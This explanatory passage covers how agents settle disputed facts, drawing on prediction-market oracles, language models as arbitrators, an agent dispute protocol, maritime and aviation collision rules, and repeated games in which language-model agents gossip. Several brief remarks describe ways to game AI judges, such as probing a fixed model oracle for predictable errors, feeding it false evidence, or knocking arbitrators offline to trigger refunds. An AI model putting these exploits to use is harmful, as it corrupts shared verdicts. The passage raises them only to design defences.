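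A similar dispute arose in December 2025, when traders disagreed over whether opening Polymarket's US site to a few testers counted as launching it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In June 2026, there was another over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a $345 million market's requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026). Polymarket can clarify a rule after betting starts but is not allowed to change the rule's basic intent. Any clarification at that stage favours one side's bets, so it is better to settle the meaning in advance.

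### Language models as judges

A language model holds no bets on the outcome of a dispute and can read it in minutes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether models would reach the same verdicts as UMA. Of the 140,582 Polymarket events in their data, users had disputed 558, and 259 of those had a final result. The researchers gave five models access to the web, told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, and took the majority of three answers from each model.

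| Model | Agreement with UMA |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, because Wen and colleagues treated UMA's result as correct in every case. A model that answered "yes" on the minerals market would have been marked correct. Suppose UMA is right in 95% of disputes and a model agrees with it in 90%. The model's accuracy is 95% if it is right every time UMA is wrong, but 85% if it repeats all of UMA's mistakes.

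The test may also have been easier than it sounds. The models could search the web, and the only safeguard against using later information was an instruction to ignore it, so they may have found reports of the verdict itself. Many disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early, and the right answer may be obvious soon afterwards. The test also included markets that settled on a second proposal after one dispute. Under Polymarket's rules, such markets never reach a vote, so part of the agreement may be with answers that nobody contested.

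Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets people would dispute. They gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, without any later news, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world and not from the wording of the rules. The suit example suggests that events and wording interact, since "suit" seems clear until someone wears a borderline one, and a rule's author can't easily foresee every such case. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting vague terms. For now, the results give agents little reason to skip a dispute procedure just because a model found their agreement clear.

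Other tests also suggest that models do best on clear-cut questions. Kota cites an accuracy of about 90% for UMA's model-based system, at half a cent per question. A system from the oracle company Chainlink was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. Kota proposes settling only unanimous, confident answers automatically. A challenge procedure could follow that step and catch some of the confident mistakes.

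### Making a model the first reporter

A model could also make the first report and leave the final decision to people. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a design that fixes a model and its instructions before betting starts, so that nobody can later influence its answer by placing bets. Only a large majority of token holders can overturn the answer.

Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong, and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share α of the votes to impose a false answer. If it is wrong, an attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − α to prevent a correction. Gensyn measures vulnerability as the larger of

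(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the measure is 0.33 if overturning the model's answer takes 65% of the votes. A threshold of 95% gives the lowest possible value, just under 0.05. The measure combines how often each attack is possible with how few votes it needs, so it isn't the probability that an attack will succeed.

The high threshold for overturning the model's answer protects correct answers, but it also makes wrong ones very hard to fix. With a threshold of 95%, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block the correction of a mistake. An attacker with a copy of the model could test it on many questions in advance and bet on those it gets wrong. Gensyn recognises this danger and recommends testing the model on past questions to find predictable errors. False evidence, such as the reading from the heated thermometer in Paris, can also lead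 a fixed model to a wrong answer.

### Disputes between software agents

Software agents that buy and sell services need a way to settle disputes much smaller than Polymarket's. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for these agents. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Stone, who works at the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted it independently in September 2026. The draft is not a standard and expires in March 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

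The protocol starts from a signed log of what an agent did. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. Such a log can prove that an agent took certain actions in a certain order, but not that those actions met the terms of the agreement.

Stone's example is an agent that books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, when its owner wanted Portland, Oregon. The log is accurate, and the order said only "Portland". Signatures on the agent's actions cannot settle the disagreement, which is about what the owner asked for.

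The reservoir agents could have the same problem. Suppose agent F's signed records prove that it drew 80 units in June after drawing 100 in May. F says it has cut its withdrawals by 20%. Another agent agrees with F on every figure in the log but says the cut should be measured from June of the previous year, when F drew only 70 units.

Stone therefore has software settle disputes that depend only on the records, such as whether a signature is valid or an agent's authority had expired. Arbitrators settle disputes about quality or meaning. So that software can settle more disputes, buyers are supposed to attach checks it can run, such as whether a document contains certain fields. If all the checks pass, the payment can go ahead automatically. A check that the hotel's address was in Oregon would have caught the mistake in the example.

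Such checks help only if someone thinks to write them. Stone cites data from Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service, suggesting that about 40% of its cases depend on ambiguous terms. The draft calls for a 90-day trial before general use, partly to find out whether buyers will write enough good checks.

For disputes that need judgement, the procedure depends on the amount at stake:

| | Up to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
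|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators | panel of AI models | panel of people |
| Time to file a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Time for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10%, from $1 to $100 | 10%, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

An agent can flag a problem, but only its owner can file a dispute. The payment stays on hold until the case ends. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to five new arbitrators, four of whom must agree. Their ruling is final. The original log stays unchanged, and the ruling takes precedence over it.

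In the hotel example, the AI panel returns $175 to the buyer and gives the hotel's side $75. The buyer also loses half of the $25 filing fee, so the vague order costs the buyer $87.50 in all. A different panel might well give the hotel more, because the hotel supplied the room that the buyer's agent booked. The draft requires arbitrators to consult earlier rulings on similar agreements, which could make outcomes more predictable but could also entrench a bad decision.

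The draft also hasn't settled what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. One table gives the buyer a refund, while the text recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators. An automatic refund would reward a buyer who managed to knock the arbitrators offline.

The AI panels could also share errors, and an appeal to five more arbitrators built on the same model would probably repeat the mistake. Stone recommends choosing arbitrators with different operators and model providers, and checking a random sample of their rulings against an independent panel. A random draw prevents either party from picking its own arbitrators, but SwarmSync.AI maintains the list they are drawn from, so both parties have to trust the company's selection.

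## Acting while the fact is still unsettled

If the reservoir is falling quickly, waiting for a verdict can do as much damage as a wrong verdict, so the agents may have to decide while the evidence is still mixed. The best decision then depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### How sure an agent needs to be

Let p be the probability that the condition holds. Acting when it doesn't hold costs c_false, and failing to act when it does costs c_missed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × c_missed. Acting is cheaper when

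p > c_false ÷ (c_false + c_missed)

If a missed cut does four times as much harm as a needless one, the agents should cut whenever the chance of a low level is above 20%.

This can mean that an agent acts against its own measurement. Agent E read 40.10 m with a sensor that can be off by 0.3 m, so the true level is between 39.80 m and 40.40 m. If every level in that range is equally likely, there is a 33% chance that the true level is below 40.0 m, and E should favour a cut. With these costs, E should favour a cut at any reading below 40.18 m, which is in effect a safety margin whose size depends on the costs.

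The agents can use the same figures to decide whether to wait for better evidence. At 33%, cutting immediately has an expected loss of 0.67. A new measurement that settled the question would remove that loss, so the agents should wait for it only if the loss from the delay is less than 0.67.

### One probability, different decisions

Agents that agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do, because their owners have different things at stake. Suppose all seven accept that the chance of a low level is 33%:

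| Owner | Cost of a needless cut | Cost of a missed cut | Cuts above | Decision at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical owner | 1 | 4 | 20% | cut |
| Farm in a critical growing week | 4 | 4 | 50% | carry on |
| Owner with a very deep intake pipe | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | carry on |

If each agent follows its own threshold, the result is a split trigger, although nobody has lied or misread anything. The table understates the problem because it shows the losses from a mistake by the whole group. An agent deciding only about its own 20 units bears the whole loss from its cut but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has even less reason to act.

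To avoid this split, the agents could agree on one threshold in advance, but they would also need a shared probability. A simpler option is to agree on what to do whenever there is doubt.

### Rules for doubt at sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) take the simpler approach. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the second ship, called the "stand-on" ship, must keep its course and speed. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the one ahead.

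Three of the rules tell an officer what to assume when the situation is unclear:

| Rule | Question | Assumption if in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Is there a risk of collision? | There is |
| 13(c) | Is my ship overtaking? | It is, so it must keep clear |
| 14(c) | Is this a head-on meeting? | It is, so my ship must turn to starboard |

Rule 7(a), as published by IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute, reads "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) quotes Rule 14(c), and *Head-on Situation*, a US Navy training text, paraphrases Rule 13(c). All three defaults favour caution, which makes sense because a needless turn wastes a few minutes, while a collision can sink a ship.

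These defaults don't help an officer who is certain but wrong. *Collision Regulations*, a report from CHIRP, a confidential scheme for reporting safety incidents, describes two ships approaching a port at 11 knots on converging courses. The officer on ship A saw a crossing in which B had to give way. CHIRP suggests that B's officer may have thought A was overtaking, in which case A had to keep clear. Each officer could therefore believe that the other ship had to keep clear. When A called B by radio, B's officer suggested that A turn to port, but A's officer refused. A finally slowed down and let B pass ahead. If A's officer had doubted whether A was overtaking, Rule 13(c) would have required A to keep clear from the start.

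The opposite mismatch can be worse. Professional Mariner describes two ships approaching almost head-on on a clear night. One crew apparently treated it as a head-on meeting and edged to starboard so that the ships would pass port side to port side. The mate on the other ship had estimated, without plotting the courses, that they would pass safely starboard to starboard. The turn meant to keep the ships apart therefore took the first ship towards the other's path, and one of the bridge crews died within minutes.

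Officers can also agree on how close two ships will pass but apply different thresholds for what is safe. In another case from CHIRP, the master of a passenger ship considered a crossing safe and held course, although the ships would pass only about one nautical mile apart. Many mariners regard two miles as the minimum in open water. CHIRP concluded that a ship required to give way should do so if the stand-on ship is concerned, even if its own master sees no danger. The more cautious party's threshold then applies to both. This resolves the disagreement, but it would also let a dishonest party make others yield by claiming to be worried.

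The regulations cover cases where the first allocation of duties fails. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) explains that under Rule 17 the stand-on ship may act once it is apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Acting too early can breach the rule.

### When software applies the rules

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that programmers have to put numbers on terms such as "safe distance" because the regulations give none. Weber and colleagues simulated ships using the same program with different numbers. Each ship had a "safety domain", an area around it that the program tried to keep clear of other ships.

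In one crossing, the give-way ship's domain extended 0.37 nautical miles ahead and the stand-on ship's extended 1.0. The give-way ship's program at first detected no danger, then switched back and forth. When the ship finally turned to starboard, its new course entered the stand-on ship's larger domain, so the stand-on ship turned too. The give-way ship then turned back to port. In overtaking tests with various settings, the ship being overtaken never kept its course and speed as it should have. All the head-on meetings ended safely, which the researchers attribute to the shape of the domains. The ships' identical duties in a head-on meeting may also have helped, because neither ship's program has to determine which of them must move.

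Ships with identical software and settings are more likely to reach matching conclusions. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), two real vessels running the same planner completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. Agents with different owners can't count on having the same software and settings.

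In *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that an autonomous ship and a crewed one negotiate when their planned manoeuvres conflict. In simulations, negotiation resolved encounters that the ships had failed to coordinate. However, negotiation requires time and a working communication channel, which a ship may not have in an emergency.

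Software can also apply Rule 7(a) directly. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model tugboat and a model drillship in a laboratory pool. A monitor calculated the range of places the drillship might reach and made the tugboat turn away as soon as a dangerous encounter was possible anywhere in that range. In head-on meetings with waves, the tugboat began turning after 5.5 seconds on average and had no collisions in eight encounters. With a monitor that used only a central prediction, it took 8.6 seconds and collided in three of eight. The researchers set up every trial to produce an encounter, so the results don't show how often the cautious monitor would order needless turns.

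Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, went further and assumed the worst of every other vessel. Their filter overrides a planned movement if some possible action by another vessel would make it unsafe. They simulated 100,000 encounters for each of three methods, with up to three other vessels approaching at once:

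| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
| Worst-case filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

The rules make behaviour predictable. The filter protects a vessel when others break the rules, or when the rules give no clear answer because they cover only pairs of vessels. The reservoir agents have no equivalent of the filter, because a ship can often prevent a collision alone but no single agent can keep the reservoir full.

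### A tie-break between aircraft

Two aircraft on a collision course need to choose opposite manoeuvres, and may have only seconds to do it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend, and its designers also had to choose a threshold for when to issue that order. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration booklet on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the system does so when the aircraft are about 25 seconds from their closest approach at 5,000 to 10,000 feet, and about 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Longer warnings give more protection but produce more unnecessary alerts. Better software can reduce this trade-off. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes a newer system, ACAS X, that works alongside TCAS and gives fewer unnecessary alerts.

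Usually one unit detects the threat first. It chooses a direction and, every second, sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. When the second unit detects the threat, it picks the opposite direction.

If two aircraft detect a collision threat at the same moment, both may choose to climb. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number then reverses its choice. The number has nothing to do with which aircraft could descend more easily, but both units can apply the rule without further communication. They can also apply it without agreeing on the exact danger, as long as they agree on which aircraft reverses.

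The tie-break coordinates the instructions, but pilots may not follow them. A project report by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a revision that engineers proposed in 2004 after European observers found a weakness when one aircraft ignored its instruction. Both aircraft could end up climbing or descending together, with one following its instruction and the other going against it. A later version of TCAS detects this pattern and can reverse the instruction.

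### Which satellite moves

Satellite operators work with explicit collision probabilities, but they don't always have the same estimates. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. SpaceX said afterwards that when the two operators last exchanged emails, the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and neither saw a need to move. Later US Air Force data raised the estimate above 1 in 1,000, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase.

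The usual threshold for moving was a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. By the formula above, an operator using that threshold treats a collision as 9,999 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. A shared threshold couldn't coordinate the two operators while one of them was using an old estimate of the chance of collision.

If both operators move their satellites without consulting each other, the satellites may end up in each other's path. A 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX addresses this by deciding in advance who moves. SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites, and NASA keeps its own on course unless SpaceX tells it otherwise. The drawback is that SpaceX has to do all the moving, and NASA depends on SpaceX's systems working.

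### A default for the reservoir

The reservoir agents can't take turns in the same way, because the reservoir needs all of them to cut. They can, however, agree on what happens if they reach no verdict by a deadline. Take the earlier example in which a verdict needs five votes and F and G always vote "not below". With the costs of 1 and 4 from above, and the level equally likely to be 39.9 m or 40.1 m, the two possible defaults compare as follows:

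| If there is no verdict | Missed cuts at 39.9 m | Needless cuts at 40.1 m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 87% | 0.4% | 1.74 |
| Cut | 21% | 21% | 0.52 |

Cutting by default also makes some disagreements harmless. If A counts five votes for "below" and D counts only four, both still cut, A because it has a verdict and D by default. The agents can still act differently if only some of them count five votes for "not below".

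Any default gives some agents a reason to create doubt. If the agents carry on when in doubt, F and G need only prevent a verdict, which they can do whenever one honest agent misreads the level. They don't have to convince anyone that the level is high. If the agents cut when in doubt, that tactic backfires, but agents that want everyone to cut, perhaps because they act for a town downstream, could exploit doubt instead. The safer default is the one that works against whoever is best able to create doubt.

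### Duties that grow with the shortfall

A fixed threshold makes small lies valuable, because moving the result by a centimetre can cancel the whole cut. Suppose D reads 40.05 m, while F and G read 39.90 m but report 40.60 m. Their lie raises the median from 39.90 m to 40.05 m and saves each owner 20 units of water.

Under the sliding scale suggested earlier, where the required cut rises from zero at 40.5 m to 20% at 39.5 m, the same lie would reduce the cut only from 12% to 9%, saving each owner 3 units. If avoiding the full 20-unit cut is worth 10, saving 3 units is worth 1.5. With 5% of reports audited, a penalty above 30 would then deter the lie, instead of one above 200.

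The drawback is that small lies now benefit an agent's owner more often. With the original readings, in which D read 39.95 m, false reports from F and G didn't change the outcome under the fixed threshold, but under the sliding scale they would save each owner one unit. The scale also gives less protection just below the old threshold, since a 12% cut by all seven agents saves 84 units instead of 140.

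Graded duties are also harder to follow and to check. An observer can easily tell whether a valve is shut, but not whether an agent has cut by 12% or 11%. Weber and colleagues quote a collision rule under which ships should avoid a series of small course changes, because other ships might not notice them. TCAS once gave pilots graded instructions to reduce their rate of climb or descent, announced as "Adjust vertical speed", but some pilots increased it instead. According to the booklet on SKYbrary, the designers replaced these instructions with "Level off", which requires more than is necessary but is hard to misunderstand.

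### Acting first and compensating later

The agents could also cut provisionally, keep investigating, and compensate the owners if the cut proves needless. This works best when the provisional action is easier to undo than the alternative. Here the cut is easier to undo, because the water it saves can still be used later, while a payment can't refill an empty reservoir.

Compensation can also bring different thresholds closer together. In the earlier table, a needless cut costs the farm 4. If the farm would get 3 of that back, its threshold falls from 50% to 20%, the same as a typical owner's. But only the farm knows its real loss, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

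If all seven owners make a needless cut, they all lose, so none can compensate another without adding to its own loss. They could build up a compensation fund in advance, or let each owner draw an extra 20 units later, although the extra water would come too late for a crop that had already died. A downstream town that can demand provisional cuts could also pay into the fund, which would discourage it from raising false alarms.

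Generous compensation gives owners less reason to question an alarm. A typical owner that gets half its loss back should accept a cut at any probability above 11%. An owner that gets everything back has no reason to question even a baseless alarm, and one that gets more than its loss has a reason to cause one. Whoever benefits from the provisional arrangement also has a reason to delay the final verdict, so the agreement needs to set an end date for the arrangement.

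### Who has to prove the fact

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. A standard of "more likely than not" treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If failing to cut when the level is low is four times as harmful as cutting unnecessarily, agents that want a cut should have to show only a 20% chance that the level is low. This is equivalent to requiring agents that want to keep pumping to show at least an 80% chance that it isn't. A challenge procedure puts the burden on whoever objects to the first report.

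The party without the burden of proof gains by hiding evidence or confusing the issue. If A has to prove that the level is low, F can help its own case by losing its sensor log. Requiring F to produce the log, and counting a missing log against it, removes that advantage but also penalizes honest agents whose logs are lost through a real fault.

Agreements often leave such questions open. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman hid terms from real contracts, typically provisions about what happens if some event occurs, and tested whether readers could work them out from the rest of the contract. Language models predicted the hidden term correctly 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. An arbitrator could use such a prediction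 as evidence of what the reservoir's owners would have agreed to do while the fact was in doubt. The prediction would be least reliable if the owners had wanted an unusual rule, so they would do better to write the rule down.

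## How disputed facts wear down long-term cooperation

Bonds, arbitrators and courts can make agents obey a verdict. If the reservoir agents have none of these, they can punish an agent that breaks the rule only by refusing to cooperate with it. This punishment is also a conditional obligation. If an agent draws more than its share, the others must stop cooperating with it, but they may disagree about whether it drew too much.

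Economists study such arrangements as repeated games. Results known as folk theorems show that patient players can often sustain cooperation, because they would lose more from the later breakdown of cooperation than they would gain by cheating now. Suppose a month in which all seven agents cut is worth 15 more to each owner than a month in which none do, and an agent that secretly skips its own cut gains 10.

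### Permanent retaliation

The harshest strategy, which game theorists call Grim, is to cooperate until someone breaks the rule and then never cooperate again. If the agents can see exactly how much the others pump, this threat deters cheating and nobody has to carry it out.

Suppose that in 2% of months a faulty meter shows a violation that didn't happen. Cooperation then ends after 50 months on average, although nobody has cheated. If each of the seven agents has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly accused each month, the average falls to less than eight months.

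### A signal that everyone sees

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that has to police itself while demand is uncertain. No firm sees how much the others sell, but all see the same market price. A low price may mean that a member has oversold, or only that demand was weak. In the model, the firms start a price war when the price falls below a set threshold, and return to cooperating after a fixed time.

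The reservoir agents could use the water level at the end of each month in the same way. Suppose it is suspiciously low in 2% of months when everyone complies, and in 52% of months when one agent cheats. After a suspicious reading, all seven stop cutting for T months. If no one cheats, they cooperate in 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02T) of all months.

Cheating once raises the chance of a punishment by 50 percentage points. If T is 1, a patient agent that cheats loses an average of 7.4 as a result, which is less than the 10 it gains. If T is 2, it loses an average of 14.4, so cheating leaves it worse off, and the agents still cooperate 96% of the time.

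If the threat of punishment works, nobody cheats, and everyone can work out that each suspicious reading is a false alarm. They must still carry out the punishment, because otherwise they would gain by cheating. Because the signal is public, it is common knowledge when the punishment starts and ends, so nobody mistakes it for a new attack.

A shared signal becomes less useful as the group grows. If one of seven agents skips its cut in water use, the reservoir may drop visibly, but with 7,000 agents the drop would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves that if no single player's action noticeably changes the signals, players can do little better than act as they would in a single round. A large group therefore needs to measure each agent's use separately, with a meter on each pump.

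### When each agent sees something different

Under private monitoring, each agent gets its own noisy signal of what the others did and can't see the signals they get. Suppose A, B and C all follow the same rule for responding to violations, and A's gauge wrongly shows that B overdrew, so A stops cutting its withdrawals. B knows that it complied, so it treats A's response as an unprovoked violation and retaliates. C's gauge showed B complying, so C also treats A as the offender.

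The difference from public monitoring lies in how much one agent's signal reveals about another's. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, describe two players who each see a "good" or "bad" signal of the other's move. An error affects only one particular player with probability ε and both players with probability ξ. If A gets a false alarm, the chance that B has one too is

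ξ ÷ (ε + ξ)

Suppose each player's total error rate is 2%. If errors always affect both players at once, then when A sees a bad signal, A can be sure that B saw one too. If errors are independent, the chance that B also saw one is only 2%, so B almost certainly expects cooperation to continue.

If both agents are supposed to be cooperating and A's reading suggests that B cheated, A should conclude that the reading was wrong and that retaliating would only start a fight. But if A always reasons this way, B can cheat freely. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that a general folk theorem for private monitoring was long an open problem, mainly because there is no common signal. Takuo Sugaya later proved one that doesn't require the players to communicate.

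### Reports from agents with nothing to gain

A simpler solution is to let the players communicate. Two 1998 papers, Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, let players announce what they had seen. The announcements supply the missing public signal. They are unverified and don't directly affect payoffs, so the players must have no reason to lie.

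The main idea is to keep an agent's report from affecting its own future payoff. Suppose A and C watch B's pump. If they report that B overdrew, B gives up some water in later months, and D, E, F and G share it. A and C then gain nothing by accusing B falsely. They gain nothing by being honest either, but *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) proves a folk theorem in which players strictly prefer to tell the truth.

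Holding back the reports can reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose the watchers flag B in 2% of months when it complies and 52% of months when it cheats:

| Reports | B loses | Average yearly cost to an honest B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 20 for each flag | 4.8 |
| Yearly | 125 if it has two or more flags | 2.9 |

Both penalties are large enough to remove the gain from cheating, whether B cheats for one month or all twelve. The yearly version works only if B doesn't know how many flags it has. If B learned at the start of December that it had none, it could cheat that month without penalty, because a single flag doesn't trigger one.

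These theorems show that no agent gains by deviating alone. They don't rule out F and G agreeing to clear each other and accuse A.

Reports also have to reach everyone intact. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) considers players who can observe and message only their neighbours. It proves that a folk theorem holds exactly when the network is 2-connected, which means that removing any one player leaves the rest connected. If the reservoir agents sat in a line along a canal, B could suppress or alter everything the others heard about A. In a ring, news about A could also reach them without passing through B.

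### Forgiving strategies

Agents that can't share reports can still limit the damage by retaliating less. The simplest alternative to Grim is tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move. Its weakness is that one false alarm can start a long exchange of retaliation:

| Strategy | Rule | After one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | copy the other's last move | the two take turns retaliating until another error |
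| Generous tit-for-tat | the same, but sometimes let a defection pass | retaliation soon dies out |
| Tit-for-two-tats | retaliate only after two defections in a row | nothing happens |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate if both made the same move last time | both defect together once, then cooperate |

If two agents play tit-for-tat and each misreads the other's move 2% of the time, they end up cooperating in half of all rounds. A lower error rate would delay the decline but lead to the same result. If they instead leave 30% of apparent defections unpunished, they cooperate in 96% of rounds.

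Too much generosity encourages cheating. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5, the partner has to retaliate at least 20% of the time to make cheating unprofitable, and slightly more often when there is noise.

Waiting for a second offence in a row helps even an unforgiving agent. If false alarms occur in 2% of rounds, the first one comes after 50 rounds on average, and the first two in a row after about 2,550. But a partner who recognises tit-for-two-tats can cheat every other round without triggering a response.

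### How people play under noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle this trade-off. They had 384 people play repeated games in pairs. In each round, a player could pay a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. The game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round. In some groups, the computer reversed players' moves at random. Players saw the resulting move but not whether their partner had intended it.

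The table shows the results when the benefit was four times the cost. "Lenient" players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, and "forgiving" players resumed cooperation after retaliating:

| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players said they had ignored a first defection because they assumed it was an error, and this worked well. The researchers calculated what each strategy would earn on average against the mix of strategies people used when the chance of error was 1 in 8. Tit-for-two-tats, which ignores a single defection, would earn 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for Grim and 21.0 for always defecting. A player who defected once and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have earned very slightly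 more than any of these, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Leniency was not the best choice when the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost. Players then cooperated 32% of the time, and always defecting earned the most. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database records one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

The players had an easier task than agents under private monitoring, because both saw the same moves. If one retaliated, the other could look back and see why. B can't do this in the earlier example, because it has no record of the false reading that made A stop cutting.

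### Judging strangers by their records

Agents that rarely deal with the same partner twice can't rely on personal retaliation, so they need to know how a new partner has treated others. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies records that only count how often a player has apparently defected. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K apparent defections on record.

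If 2% of an honest agent's cooperative acts are wrongly recorded as defections, it gets a mark every 50 rounds on average. With K = 3, it would lose its good standing after about 150 rounds even if it always cooperated. A higher K protects honest agents for longer, but it also lets an agent with a clean record cheat several times without consequence.

Records that only mark defections don't show why an agent defected. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat gets the same mark as the cheat. Clark and colleagues find that these records can reliably support cooperation only if an agent gains considerably more by defecting against a partner who defects than against one who cooperates. They can't do so if the gain is the same in both cases.

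Sometimes outsiders can't tell who defected. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) considers players who learn only that a past interaction ended in conflict, with each side blaming the other. Full cooperation is then possible only if a defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. Otherwise, the victims' damaged reputations lead others to defect against them too, and defection spreads.

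### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can keep each other honest by gossiping. In each round of the main game, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. Each group had nine agents, and no pair met twice. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff.

If only the donor and recipient see what happened, the only equilibrium is provably for everyone to refuse, because giving lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and nothing the donor does affects how anyone treats it later. The proof assumes that a pair never meets again and that nobody else reacts to the donor's choice. But a recipient who got nothing could react by refusing its next partner, who could refuse another, until the refusals reached the donor who started them. Heller and Mohlin explain that this threat can support cooperation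 in theory but fails if even a few agents don't adjust their behaviour to what others do.

Gossip changes the incentives. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. If donors give only to agents with a good reputation, an agent that gives loses 1 now and can expect to gain 5 the next time it is the recipient. Zhu and colleagues show that giving is then worthwhile if the agent values the next round at least a fifth as much as the current one. Recipients have no reason to lie, because their messages don't affect how others treat them. Gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal refusal is still an equilibrium.

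The proof leaves one problem open. A donor that refuses to help a known cheat is also reported as a defector, so it would do better to help. The agents could solve this by not counting such refusals as defections, since the public log shows who had a bad reputation at the time.

The last column of the table comes from a further test in which donors could also post their own account of what they had done. The figures are the percentages of rounds in which donors gave:

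| Model | No gossip | Gossip by recipients | Gossip by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 71 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 15 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 |

Recipients' gossip increased cooperation for every model, but not always through correct reasoning about the incentives. For example, GPT-4o Mini also gave 96% of the time in a version with a known last round, where refusing is the only equilibrium. Each figure comes from only five runs of 36 rounds, some models varied widely between runs, and all eight models are now old.

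The agents also had to understand the gossip the same way. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's rate fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% once the researchers told the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning.

### What false gossip does

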